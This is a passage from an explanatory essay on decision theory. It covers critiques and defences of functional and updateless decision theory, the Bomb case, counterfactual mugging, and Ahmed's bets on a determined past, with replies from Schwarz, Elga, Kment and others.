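Schwarz explains in *On Functional Decision Theory* why this is serious. Mathematicians often suppose something false in order to refute it, such as that there is a largest prime number, and accept whatever follows, including contradictions. Since everything follows from a mathematical falsehood, an agent who reasons this way has to conclude that if the function output "take", her twin would take and would also give, so she can't compare the two outputs. MacAskill reaches a similar result by trying to imagine the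 nearest world where 6,288 + 1,048 isn't 7,336. Physics depends on mathematics, so he ends up imagining a world without atoms, where nothing has any value.

The agent might try to suppose the falsehood while staying certain of basic arithmetic. Her new probabilities would then be incoherent, because basic arithmetic implies that the function outputs "give", and coherence requires her to be at least as sure of what a claim implies as of the claim itself. Yudkowsky and Soares also claim that a theorem of Joyce's, which derives expected-utility reasoning from conditions on preferences and beliefs, applies to FDT as well. Schwarz points out that the incoherence undermines this claim, because the theorem assumes coherent probabilities.

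FDT recommends giving to the twin and one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. He also asks whether an agent who supposes that FDT recommended taking should suppose that it still recommended one-boxing. If she supposes that it recommended two-boxing instead, she might give to her twin partly because of what she could win from a predictor in a different game.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people already cope with such reasoning. For example, mathematicians discuss what would follow if the twin prime conjecture (that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two) were false, although either the conjecture or its denial is probably contradictory. Yudkowsky and Soares add that a follower of FDT needs to answer only a narrow question, such as how a predictor's forecast would change if the function had a different output.

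The comparison works best while the agent is still deliberating. Like the mathematicians, she doesn't yet know which supposition is false, so she can consider each without contradicting anything she has worked out. But the reply then creates a different problem, because if "give" and "take" are just two possibilities she is unsure about, she could compare them using ordinary conditional probabilities. Yudkowsky and Soares mention that some supporters hope for an evidential version of FDT that would do this. As Bentham's Bulldog argued, such a version would probably recommend not smoking in the smoking lesion problem, unless its supporters could say which evidence counts.

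Yudkowsky and Soares instead assume that the agent already has a graph showing what depends on the function's output. She sets one node and follows the arrows, as a CDT agent does, and never has to derive anything from a contradiction. (Other researchers have tried to define these suppositions using what a program can prove about its own code.) Critics ask where the graph comes from. Another commenter on the 2026 critique answered that causal graphs have almost the same problem, since Pearl's definitions are fairly circular and, on Lewis's account, it may be unclear which possible world is closest to ours. If CDT can rely on causal graphs without a complete account of interventions, perhaps FDT can rely on graphs like the calculator graph.

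The comparison is only partly fair, because researchers can test a causal graph by experiment. They can give a drug to people chosen at random and see who recovers, whereas nobody can randomly vary the output of a fixed function. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that FDT has no counterpart to Pearl's account of how to learn causal structure, and call this perhaps the largest open problem for the theory. Part of FDT's graph can still be tested. We can give two calculators thousands of different sums, or put two twins through many different choices, and see whether they keep agreeing. Consistent agreement would be good evidence that they compute the same function, and the test involves no impossible suppositions. But it wouldn't settle whether an agent should suppose that her twin's act changes along with her own.

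Yudkowsky and Soares claim that CDT also relies on impossible suppositions, because its followers imagine their act changing while their decision function stays the same. They compare this to imagining that a working calculator shows 3,159 for 6,288 + 1,048. Schwarz disagrees. He says that when we ask what would happen if you one-boxed, we imagine that your decision function outputs one-boxing, and that several detailed versions of CDT don't use impossible propositions.

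He also wonders why FDT needs impossible suppositions. The agent could instead suppose that she is the kind of person who gives in this problem, which is possible, since some people are. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar proposal, on which the agent imagines having a different decision function. They object that she would still have to imagine every predictor of her actual function changing its forecast to match. The same difficulty arises with the twin. If the agent supposes that she is a giver and holds fixed that her twin is just like her, then her twin gives too, and giving is better by $999,000. If she holds fixed what her twin is actually like, taking is better by $1,000. Neither supposition is contradictory, so a complete theory of impossible suppositions wouldn't by itself settle which one she should use.

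## The Bomb case: following the best policy after seeing the prediction

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the agent doesn't yet know what her twin will do. FDT is much harder to accept when the agent has already seen the prediction and its result. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill devised a case called Bomb to show this.

The agent faces two open boxes, Left and Right, and must take one. Left holds a live bomb, and if she takes it she will certainly burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago ran a simulation of her to find out which box she would take. If he predicted Right, he put a bomb in Left, and if he predicted Left, he put nothing there. He errs only once in a trillion trillion cases. He left a note saying that he predicted Right and put the bomb in Left. She is the last person in the universe, has a happy life,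 and knows that nobody will ever predict her actions again.

CDT recommends Right, because the bomb is there whichever box she takes and losing $100 is better than dying. EDT also recommends Right, since she already knows where the bomb is and her choice would give her no further evidence about it. FDT recommends Left. The predictor's simulation computed the same function as the agent, so when she supposes that this function outputs "Left", she also supposes that the predictor foresaw Left and planted no bomb. On that supposition, she takes Left, lives and keeps her $100.

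MacAskill thinks FDT's advice in Bomb is far less plausible than the worst advice CDT or EDT gives. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz calls FDT's similar advice about blackmail "insane", since someone who could escape ruin by paying $1 should obviously pay. But he admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

### What each policy costs

FDT's defenders assess the choice from before the prediction. Let D be how bad burning to death is for the agent, in dollars, and compare two policies for what to do on seeing the bomb. (If Left turns out to be empty, she takes it for free under either policy.)

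Take Left: 10⁻²⁴ × D

Take Right: (1 − 10⁻²⁴) × $100, or almost exactly $100

Taking Left is the better policy if D is below about $10²⁶. If death is as bad for her as losing a billion dollars, that policy costs her a millionth of a billionth of a dollar on average. If she wouldn't accept even the smallest chance of burning to death to save $100, then taking Right is the better policy, and FDT's defenders should recommend it too.

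Few people have reliable intuitions about such numbers. One commenter under MacAskill's critique suggested replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and making the predictor less accurate. If the predictor errs 1% of the time, the policy of taking Left costs $10 on average and the policy of taking Right costs $99. An agent who has read the note still knows that Left will cost her $1,000 and Right only $100. So the conflict doesn't depend on the horror of the original case, though the horror probably explains part of why people react so strongly.

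It is also hard to believe in a predictor this good. If death is as bad as losing a billion dollars, the policy of taking Left is better only if it carries less than a one in ten million chance of death. A commenter under *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, a 2025 defence of FDT, points out that a little uncertainty about the set-up is therefore enough to favour Right. Anyone who imagines the case realistically will have that uncertainty, but the thought experiment rules it out.

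### What the simulated agent sees

The calculation depends on what the simulated agent saw, which MacAskill doesn't say. Suppose she saw an empty Left box. The real agent could then have a policy of taking Left when it is empty and Right when it holds a bomb. The predictor would foresee Left and almost always plant no bomb. If he made a mistake, the real agent would see the bomb and pay $100. This policy costs $100 × 10⁻²⁴ on average, which is less than D × 10⁻²⁴ if death is worse than losing $100. Under the best policy, she would then take Right on seeing a bomb, and the case would be no objection to following that policy.

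The objection works only if the simulated agent sees the bomb and the note. But some agents would do the opposite of whatever a note predicted, and a predictor who always left them an honest note would always be wrong. Another commenter under the 2025 defence points out that an agent who might find no note, a note predicting Left or a note predicting Right has eight possible policies, not two.

We can repair the case by having the predictor consider only what she would do if she saw a bomb in Left and a note saying that he foresaw Right. If he predicts that she would take Right, he puts the bomb in Left. Otherwise, he leaves Left empty. The calculation above is then correct.

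### Updateless decision theory

UDT relies most directly on this calculation. Wei Dai proposed it in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which *Timeline of decision theory* dates to August 2009. He asks readers to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm must choose an output, and it has access to its own source code and a string of data, X, that contains all its memories and sensory information.

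McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out a version in which the algorithm compares whole policies:

Expected utility of f = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

Here f is a policy, E ranges over the ways the world might go, M(f, E) is the weight the algorithm gives to E if it follows f, and U(E) is how good E is. The algorithm finds the best policy without using X. When it receives X, it looks up the act that this policy assigns to X and performs it. The agent's observation therefore determines which part of the policy she carries out, but it doesn't change the probabilities she uses to choose the policy.

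UDT thus reduces what an agent ought to do to the action that the best policy, judged by her earlier beliefs, assigns to her present situation. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as doing whatever your earlier self would have committed to do. In Bomb, the policy "take Left on seeing a bomb" gets nearly all its value from cases in which there is no bomb, where the agent never has to carry it out.

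*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) argues that to take Left, the agent must both choose between policies instead of acts and stop conditioning on what she has observed. If she compares policies but takes it as given that the bomb is there, every policy of taking Left when she sees the bomb ends in her death, so she takes Right. The paper describes FDT as combining updatelessness with a different notion of causality. Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer to formalize FDT with policies, although their paper compares acts for simplicity.

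*Embedded Agency* illustrates updatelessness with a card game in which nobody simulates the agent. Alice draws a high or a low card with equal probability and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she draws a low card, she can show it and lose nothing. But if Bob knows that she shows low cards, he will infer that a hidden card is high, so she will lose $1 whenever she draws a high card, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, Bob says 0.5 and she loses 25 cents every time. A follower of UDT therefore keeps a low card hidden, even though showing it would save her 25 cents.

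### Counterfactual mugging

*Embedded Agency* treats the card game as equivalent to a problem that Vladimir Nesov introduced in 2009 in *Counterfactual Mugging*. Omega, an honest being who is very good at predicting people, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid on tails. Omega now tells her that the coin landed tails and asks for the money. Paying will bring her nothing. Before the toss, and assuming that Omega makes no mistakes, the two policies are worth:

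Pay on tails: 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

Refuse on tails: $0

UDT recommends paying. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* notes that followers of CDT and EDT refuse when Omega asks, although they would see the value of agreeing if asked beforehand. Paying is the better policy as long as Omega's predictions are right more than 50.5% of the time. UDT's recommendation also depends on the agent's earlier beliefs. If she had thought the coin had less than about a 1% chance of landing heads, UDT would recommend refusing.

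The hitchhiker who pays the driver has at least got a ride out of the desert, but the agent in the counterfactual mugging gives up $100 for winnings she knows she didn't get and never will. The counterfactual mugging is therefore a purer test of UDT than the hitchhiker case, and its stakes are much lower than Bomb's.

UDT is easier to defend in a symmetrical version. Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid had it landed the other way. An agent who always pays gains $9,900 either way, and one who always refuses gains nothing. But once the coin has landed, the $10,000 depends on what the agent would have done if it had landed the other way, so under CDT she should still keep her $100.

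### Guaranteed Payoffs

MacAskill argues that any plausible decision theory should satisfy a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. If an agent is certain which state of the world she is in and what each act would give her, she should choose the act that gives her the most utility. In Bomb, the agent knows that Left means burning to death and Right means losing $100. FDT violates the principle because it recommends Left.

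One might object that nobody should be completely certain of any empirical fact. MacAskill replies that an agent is certain of whatever is part of her evidence, and that a similar principle for near certainty would support the same argument.

Demski replied that FDT can accept the principle for an agent who was certain from the start. The agent in Bomb wasn't, because the description of the problem includes the predictor's error rate. He compares her to a gambler who takes a bet at a trillion trillion to one in her favour, loses, and complains that it was a bad bet. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory*, a post from 2021, quotes a similar comparison, that we don't call people foolish for boarding a plane that then crashes.

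These comparisons support having the policy, but they leave out the choice the agent still has. The gambler can't take back her stake and the passengers can't get off the plane, but the agent in Bomb can still take Right. If she follows the policy anyway, she is more like a passenger with a parachute who stays in her seat because she resolved before take-off never to use it.

Demski also explains the disagreement using game theory. We can draw Bomb as a tree, with branches for the predictor's possible mistakes and for the agent's choices. UDT picks the plan with the highest expected value for the whole tree. CDT also requires the plan to be best from each point the agent might reach, which game theorists call subgame optimality. Guaranteed Payoffs applies this requirement to points where nothing uncertain remains. The principle is therefore natural for someone who already thinks a plan must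 stay best as it unfolds, but it gives a follower of UDT little independent reason to accept that requirement.

### Whether the situation can arise

*A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* argues that people who take Left almost never face the bomb. In all but one of 10²⁴ cases, the predictor foresees their choice and leaves the box empty.

A commenter under the post goes further, arguing that a thought experiment can describe an agent as seeing a bomb without guaranteeing that there is one. Her policy affects which situations occur, and a predictor can work out how she would respond to a situation that never happens, so the description may only be part of the predictor's calculation. Another reader finds this incoherent, because if something is happening to him, it is real.

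The commenter would be right if the predictor were infallible, because nobody who takes Left could then find a real bomb there, and the story would be inconsistent for such an agent. But MacAskill allows the predictor to make mistakes, so someone who takes Left can face a real bomb, however rarely. That rarity explains why the policy carries little expected loss, but not why she should carry it out when the rare case occurs. Appealing to rarity also doesn't help with counterfactual mugging, where the coin lands tails half the time whatever the agent's policy is.

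### Whether the agent is the simulation

Another reply, from the 2025 defence, is that MacAskill is wrong to say that the agent takes Left knowing she will burn. The simulated agent sees the same bomb and note as the real one, so neither can tell which she is. If she is the simulation, taking Left burns nobody and leads the predictor to leave the real Left box empty.

The post compares this to a person waking up in one of two identical rooms after a coin toss. A box in the room contains $10,000 if the coin landed heads and a $100 fine if it landed tails. Taking the box is worth $4,950 on average, and it makes no sense to ask what she should do given that the coin landed tails, because she can't tell how it landed. The post claims that counterfactual mugging has the same structure if Omega predicts people by simulating them.

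This reply seems to offer causal decision theorists a way to follow the best policy without changing their theory. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, examine how far it works. Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem thinks there is a 50% chance that she is the predictor's simulation. If she is, one-boxing causes the real box to be full, which is worth $1,000,000. If she isn't, one-boxing costs her $1,000. Under CDT, one-boxing is therefore better by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500. Cooper and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, CDT endorses the policy that was best in advance. But CDT may endorse other policies too, and the method can fail if a tiny change in the agent's policy makes the other party's behaviour change abruptly.

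In Bomb, this reasoning supports two opposite answers. Suppose the agent cares about what happens to the real person, even if she is the simulation.

- If she expects to take Right, then both she and her simulation will almost certainly see a bomb, so the chance that she is the real one is about 50%. Taking Left would save $100 if she is the simulation and kill her if she isn't. Right is better if death is worse than losing $200.
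- If she is sure that she takes Left on seeing a bomb, then the real agent almost never sees one, so she is almost certainly the simulation. Taking Right would make the predictor plant a bomb, and the real agent would then take it. Left is better.

So the thought that she may be a simulation gives her a reason to take Left only if she already expects to take Left. Most people expect to take Right, and they can accept all of the reply's claims about simulations and still take Right.

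The reply also fails for a purely selfish agent. A commenter on MacAskill's critique imagines that the simulation ends as soon as it chooses. If the agent is the simulation, her choice makes no difference to her. If she is real, Left kills her, so she should take Right. UDT can't represent this kind of selfishness, because it assigns value to whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is "me". The commenter sees this as a real problem for using UDT to guide humans, who may well have such values, but not for using it to design an AI, since the designer needn't build them in.

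Finally, the predictor might deduce what the agent would do by analysing her brain, without running a simulation. FDT presumably still recommends Left, since the prediction depends on the function she computes, but she no longer has any particular reason to think that she is inside a prediction. Some defenders answer that any sufficiently accurate model of a conscious person would itself be conscious. That is a strong claim to base a decision theory on, and FDT's own argument for Left doesn't need it.

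### Whether the principle proves too much

Several commenters point out that Guaranteed Payoffs also implies that paying the driver in the hitchhiker case is wrong, since the hitchhiker already knows he is safe. Anyone who thinks he should pay has to reject the principle. But MacAskill already holds that paying is the wrong act, however good it is to be the kind of person who pays.

The reply also assumes that someone who would pay the driver should take Left, but on some views the cases differ. Gauthier's later test compares keeping a commitment with never having made it, and by this test the hitchhiker should pay. Keeping a commitment to Left in Bomb fails the test, because without the commitment the agent would have lost $100 and lived. Keeping a commitment to pay in counterfactual mugging also fails once the agent has seen tails, since the commitment has brought her nothing.

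| View | Hitchhiker in the city | Counterfactual mugging after tails | Bomb after reading the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT, EDT and Guaranteed Payoffs | Keep the money | Refuse | Take Right |
| Gauthier's later test | Pay | Refuse | Take Right |
| UDT | Pay | Pay | Take Left, if D is below $10²⁶ |

The middle row fits many people's intuitions, but anyone known to apply Gauthier's later test would never get Omega's $10,000, because Omega would foresee the refusal. A follower of UDT will say that this view has the same fault as CDT, only in fewer cases.

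### Keeping a commitment

One can recommend Left without claiming it is the best act. The "great commitment" is to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to, and it covers Bomb as well as the hitchhiker case. Someone who made it long ago can agree with MacAskill that she would now be better off taking Right. She takes Left anyway, out of loyalty to the earlier self who adopted the cheaper policy. She doesn't have to believe her choice influences a dead predictor or benefits versions of her who found the box empty.

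This proposal keeps UDT's recommendation but gives up the reduction of ought, because it takes the best policy to determine only what the agent has committed herself to do. What she rationally ought to do still depends on the acts available to her.

However, the timing is a problem, as it was for the unconscious hitchhiker. Causal reasoning can justify a commitment that covers Bomb only if she made it before the simulation. To justify a later one, she would have to value policies as FDT or UDT does, and the proposal was attractive because it didn't require that.

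Commenters on MacAskill's critique encountered a related difficulty. One said that even a selfish agent would want to bind herself to taking Left before opening her eyes. Another replied that if she hadn't bound herself, it would be rational for her to take Right, and the first agreed.

Even an agent who committed to Left in time needs a reason to keep that commitment if she can still take Right, and loyalty to her past self has to matter more to her than her life. If it does, Left is the best act by her present aims, and CDT recommends it too. If it doesn't, she can admit that she is breaking a promise to herself, pay the $100 and live.

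## Betting on the past: could a determined agent have done otherwise?

The predictor in Bomb died long before the agent chose, but he had to study her first. In *Causal Decision Theory Is False*, Arif Ahmed (2010) describes a case that creates a similar conflict without anyone studying the agent. Billy offers Suzie a choice between two bets on a proposition P, which he has written on a slip of paper. According to P, the state of the world yesterday was such as to cause Suzie to take Bet 2 now.

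| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | Wins $10 | Loses $1 |
| Bet 2 | Wins $1 | Loses $10 |

Suzie believes in determinism, so she thinks that the past and the laws of nature already settle which bet she takes. She also thinks she is free to take either bet. Let p be her probability that P is true. If neither bet can change the past, CDT gives:

Bet 1: p × $10 − (1 − p) × $1 = p × $11 − $1

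Bet 2: p × $1 − (1 − p) × $10 = p × $11 − $10

Bet 1 is better by $9 whether or not P is true, so CDT recommends it. But if Suzie takes Bet 1, the past can't have caused her to take Bet 2, so P is false and she is certain to lose $1. If she takes Bet 2, the past did cause her to take it, so P is true and she is certain to win $1. EDT therefore values Bet 1 at −$1 and Bet 2 at $1, so it recommends Bet 2.

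### Determinism in place of a predictor

The past state of the world corresponds to a perfect predictor in Newcomb's problem, because under determinism Suzie's act follows from it. Ahmed thinks this makes his case harder to dismiss than Newcomb's. People who two-box can say that only a "space cadet" would believe in a perfect predictor, but plenty of sensible philosophers believe in determinism and free choice. He also reports that everyone he asked, in seminars and in pubs, preferred Bet 2, including causal decision theorists, who denied that their theory recommends Bet 1.

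Billy's wording of P is a problem because, as Schwarz observes in *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, Suzie can, by taking Bet 1, make it false that the past causes her to take Bet 2. CDT then agrees that she should take Bet 2. So Ahmed gives a more exact version in *Causal Decision Theory is false*. Suzie takes Bet 1 by raising her hand and Bet 2 by lowering it. P is now the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws, guarantees that she lowers her hand. P's truth depends only on the state of the world that day, which she cannot affect.

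Schwarz also asks how Billy would find out who had won. If he watches Suzie's hand, the payment depends on her act and not on the distant past, so she should lower it. With these distractions removed, Schwarz thinks the case looks like Newcomb's problem, and he leans toward raising the hand, though without a strong intuition. Some of the agreement Ahmed found may therefore come from the looser version. But the exact version still guarantees that Suzie loses a dollar if she raises her hand.

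Two of the table's four outcomes can't happen, but Ahmed argues that the table should include them because CDT has to count them. CDT holds the past fixed while varying the act, so its calculation includes the $10 Suzie would get by raising her hand if P is true. It gives that prize some weight as long as she thinks P might be true, even though she knows that nobody who raises her hand ever collects it. Raising her hand and winning would require a violation of the laws of nature. Ahmed concludes that taking Bet 1 amounts to betting, at ten to one, that the laws will be broken in the next few minutes.

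### A broken law or a different past

Lewis's account of counterfactuals explains how CDT arrives at this. Suppose Nixon didn't press the button on his washing machine, and we ask what would have happened if he had. Lewis has us imagine a world exactly like ours until shortly before the press. Then a "small miracle" occurs, perhaps the firing of a neuron in Nixon's brain that didn't fire in the actual world, and he presses the button. After that, everything follows our laws again. The account keeps the past the same but allows a tiny violation of our laws.

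Lewis's account has strange results when the laws themselves matter. McNamara, in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, repeats an example from the philosopher Cian Dorr in which Frank has spent his career defending a deterministic law that is in fact true. On Lewis's account, if someone had put a glass of water on Frank's lectern, the law would have had an exception, and his whole career would have been devoted to a mistake.

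Dorr holds that if Suzie had acted differently, no law would have been broken, but the distant past would have differed in microscopic ways. P would then have been true if she had lowered her hand and false if she had raised it, so she should take Bet 2. Schwarz objects that lowering her hand wouldn't cause the past to be different. It is unclear why a causal decision theorist should count P in favour of the act if P is good news that the act does nothing to bring about.

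A theory that keeps the laws fixed and lets the past vary also faces the problem once P is reworded. In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment rewords P to be about which laws hold, given the state the world was actually in yesterday. The theory must then treat P as fixed, so it recommends Bet 1 again.

### Elga's proof

Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, uses two cases to show that the difficulty doesn't depend on any particular account of counterfactuals. In the first, an agent is confident, but not certain, that a deterministic theory D is true. She affirms D by raising her hand and denies it by keeping her hand down, and she cares only about being right. It seems obvious that she should affirm D. In the second case, H is the proposition that the state of the world at the start of 1900, together with D, guarantees that she raises her hand. She badly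 wants H to be true, and slightly prefers to keep her hand down. This has the structure of Newcomb's problem, with H in place of the full box, so a causal decision theorist should say that she ought to keep her hand down.

Elga proves that no theory can give both verdicts if it values each act by what the agent expects on the supposition that she performs it. This covers EDT and the usual forms of CDT. The proof can be put as follows:

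1. Suppose she raises her hand. If D is true, then H must be true as well, so H is at least as probable as D.
2. Suppose she keeps her hand down. If H is true, then D must be false, so "D is false" is at least as probable as H.
3. To recommend affirming D in the first case, the theory has to make D more probable on the supposition that she raises her hand than "D is false" is on the supposition that she doesn't.
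4. It follows that H is more probable if we suppose that she raises her hand than if we suppose that she doesn't.
5. In the second case, the theory must then recommend raising her hand whenever she wants H badly enough. That is the equivalent of one-boxing.

Elga remains a causal decision theorist, but he confesses that he wishes he didn't have to give up any of the assumptions.

Fusco replies in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* that the proof uses the same probabilities in both cases, but an agent's probabilities can change as she deliberates, as they did in the Murder Lesion case. The prizes in the first case can make her increasingly confident that she will raise her hand, and the prizes in the second can make her increasingly confident that she won't. By the time she acts, her probabilities differ between the two cases, so both verdicts can be right. If she faces both cases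 at once, the payoffs add up to a new problem. Keeping her hand down is then better whatever the facts only if she values keeping it down more than being right about D.

This answers the proof, but it doesn't help Suzie. Under CDT, Bet 1 is worth $9 more than Bet 2 at every value of p, so CDT can't recommend Bet 2, however her confidence changes while she deliberates.

Other defenders of CDT revise the counterfactuals. McNamara argues that what we should hold fixed depends on which question is salient. When people are debating whether a law is true, we hold the answer fixed, so a glass of water doesn't ruin Frank's career. McNamara says a version of CDT built on this idea gets both of Ahmed's kinds of case right. Elga had mentioned a similar approach and warned that its defenders would need to say exactly how a decision determines what to hold fixed, especially when one decision combines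 a bet on the laws with a bet on the past.

Gallow's *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking* (2022) aims to preserve the ordinary thoughts that, if you had chosen differently, no law would have been broken and the universe would have begun in the same way. Williamson and Sandgren's *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* suggests adding impossible worlds as one of two possible repairs to the standard account. Schwarz's *Decision-making under determinism* (2014) had already explored a similar idea and found a drawback. If the past and the laws guarantee that Suzie lowers her hand, and we hold both fixed while supposing that she raises it, we suppose a contradiction, and it is hard to say how good or bad a contradictory outcome would be.

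### Leaving out what can't happen

Sandgren and Williamson also proposed that an agent should ignore any outcome of an act if she is certain that the outcome would break the laws of nature. Suzie would then ignore the $10 prize for Bet 1 and the $10 loss for Bet 2, which leaves a $1 loss for Bet 1 and a $1 prize for Bet 2.

Kment's counterexample adds a coin tossed yesterday, with a 60% chance of tails. Each bet now pays $1 or nothing. Raising her hand wins if P is true or the coin landed heads, and lowering it wins if P is true and the coin landed tails. If she raises her hand, P is false, so she wins only if the coin landed heads, which has a probability of 0.4. If she lowers it, P is true, so she wins if the coin landed tails, which has a probability of 0.6. She should therefore lower it. But she could win or lose with either act, so she has nothing to ignore under the proposal. It then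 gives the same answer as ordinary CDT, which favours raising her hand by 40 cents.

Joyce instead suggests that an agent has no real choice if the past and the laws settle her act, so she should compare her options on the assumption that her act isn't settled. Kment responds with another bet. Betting on determinism pays $1,000,000 if determinism is true and nothing if it is false. Betting against it loses $1,000,000 if determinism is true and pays $1 if it is false. Someone who thinks determinism very likely should obviously bet on it, but if she sets aside the possibility that it is true, she will bet against it to gain a dollar.

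### Kment's mixture of the two theories

Kment's own theory starts from the facts that the agent's decision doesn't affect, which include the laws and, barring backward causation, the past. She should never suppose these facts to be other than they are. She should evaluate each act on the assumption that these facts leave it possible. This produces a mixture of EDT and CDT:

Value of A = w × (EDT's value for A if unaffected facts settle whether she does A) + (1 − w) × (CDT's value for A if they don't)

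Here w is her probability that unaffected facts settle whether she does A, given that they leave A possible. Because Suzie is certain of determinism, w is 1 for both bets. Only the evidential part counts, so she should take Bet 2.

In Newcomb's problem, the recommendation depends on what the agent thinks about determinism. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time and the agent thinks the opaque box is as likely to be full as empty. If she is certain that nothing outside her influence settles her choice, one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000. If she is certain that something outside her influence does settle it, EDT's usual figures apply, and one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000.

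Suppose she gives determinism a probability of 0.5 and thinks that, if it is true, she is equally likely to be determined either way. Assuming that one-boxing is possible rules out half of the determinist possibilities, so w is 0.25 / 0.75, or one third. The same goes for two-boxing. One-boxing is then worth about $663,000 and two-boxing about $338,000. With these figures, one-boxing is worth more whenever she gives determinism a probability above about 0.2%. Kment presents the theory as giving the right result in both Newcomb's and Ahmed's cases, but it recommends two-boxing here only to someone who is almost sure that determinism is false.

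The theory's advice also changes abruptly. If the agent thinks that the past gives one of her acts a 99.99% chance, the theory follows CDT, but if she thinks that the past guarantees that act, it follows EDT. Kment replies that an act with even a tiny chance is still possible, so assuming that it is possible gives her no new information. But if the past determines her act, assuming that an act is possible means assuming that the past determined that act, and she can infer from this what the predictor probably did.

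That explains the jump, but Ahmed also gives a version of the bet for a world governed partly by chance. Suppose Bet 1 wins $3 if a proposition Q about the distant past is true and loses $1 if it is false, while Bet 2 wins $1 if Q is true and loses $3 if it is false. The laws make Q 20% likely given that Suzie takes Bet 1 and 80% likely given that she takes Bet 2. People who take Bet 1 lose 20 cents on average, and people who take Bet 2 gain 20 cents. CDT still ranks Bet 1 higher, by $2, and so does Kment's formula, because w is now zero. Anyone who rejects CDT because it recommends losing bets on the past will object to Kment's theory here for the same reason.

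| View | What it does with the past and the laws | Suzie's original choice |
|---|---|---|
| CDT with Lewis's counterfactuals | Keeps the past and allows a small breach of law | Bet 1 |
| CDT with Dorr's counterfactuals | Keeps the laws and changes the past | Bet 2 |
| Ignoring outcomes that would break the laws | Keeps the past but drops two of the four outcomes | Bet 2 |
| Kment | Never supposes either to be different | Bet 2 |
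| EDT | Treats the act as evidence about both | Bet 2 |

### Whether "ought" implies "can"

Many philosophers hold that an agent ought to do something only if she can do it. Suppose the past and the laws of nature guarantee that an agent will take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. If that means she can't take just one, then by this principle it is false that she ought to.

An incompatibilist thinks that determinism rules out the ability to do otherwise. On this view, an agent can one-box only if one-boxing is consistent with the actual past and laws, so the argument succeeds. But it doesn't help two-boxers, because if someone is determined to one-box, it is equally false that she ought to two-box. In a deterministic world, nobody would fail to do what she ought, and we couldn't use decision theory to criticize anyone's choice.

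An incompatibilist could use this to defend CDT, by saying that the theory has no advice for Suzie because she isn't free. Ahmed replies that any evidence for determinism would then be evidence that CDT doesn't apply to people like us, and that we should prefer a theory that does. The argument also gives Suzie no help while she deliberates. She knows that one of her two acts is impossible in the incompatibilist's sense, but not which. (For this reason, some theorists count an act as an option as long as the agent can't yet rule it out.)

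A compatibilist thinks that an agent can do something, in the sense that matters here, if she would do it were she to decide to. Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, agrees that in one sense of "can", determinism implies that nobody can do anything except what they actually do, but he thinks this sense is irrelevant to decision theory. He contrasts someone who has fallen out of a helicopter with a hiker at a fork in the path. The first person will hit the ground whatever she wants or believes, but whether the hiker turns left or right depends on her beliefs and desires and on how she combines them to reach a decision. That is enough for the hiker to have a choice, even if someone could have predicted it.

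A known weakness of the simple version of this account is that someone terrified of spiders might touch one if she decided to, but be unable to make that decision. Schwarz therefore requires that the decision itself be available, meaning that some possible change in her beliefs and desires would lead her to make it. He admits that it is unclear whether wanting to touch the spider counts as a possible change. He also requires the act to result from a decision, because someone can't believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia just by deciding to, even though different evidence might convince her.

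By this standard, an agent whose two-boxing is determined can still one-box. She would do it if she wanted less money, for instance, or strongly disliked transparent boxes. Two-boxers therefore can't use "ought implies can" to rule out that she ought to one-box. But her ability to one-box doesn't show that she ought to, since an agent whose one-boxing is determined can also two-box.

Because this account uses the word "would", the dispute about counterfactuals applies to it too. Suppose Suzie is determined to lower her hand. If she had decided to raise it, her hand would have gone up, whether we imagine a small violation of the laws of nature or a different past. So Lewis and Dorr can agree that she could have taken Bet 1. They disagree about whether she could have won it, because on Lewis's account she would have won $10 and on Dorr's she would have lost $1. Knowing what she can do with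 her hand is therefore not enough to determine which bet she ought to take.

### What is left of the reduction of choice

As Salamon pointed out, a deterministic agent never reaches a physical moment at which several futures are open. An incompatibilist who thinks that choosing requires such a moment must conclude that this agent never chooses, even when its dispositions are triggered and its algorithm gives outputs. She could still accept a reduction to dispositions that work by chance, such as a disposition to one-box 95% of the time, or to an algorithm with a random step, because one-boxing and two-boxing are then both possible given the same past. Many incompatibilists would reject these versions too, because they think chance alone isn't enough for choice.

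FDT's case for cooperating with a twin relies on the idea that choosing is a mathematical function having a certain value. The incompatibilist has most reason to reject this idea, because the value of a function for a given input couldn't have been different even if the laws of physics involved chance.

A compatibilist can accept that choosing is an algorithm producing its output, provided that the algorithm works from the agent's beliefs and desires. Reducing choices to dispositions needs a similar restriction, because sugar is disposed to dissolve in water but doesn't choose to.

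The function version is also defensible, at least as an account of ability. If the agent had believed or wanted something else, the same function would have received a different input and might have returned "one-box". So we can say that she could have one-boxed without supposing any mathematical falsehood. But FDT requires the agent to work out what would follow if the function returned something different for its actual input, and the compatibilist's sense of "can" doesn't determine that.

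## A program that can read its own code: what its options are

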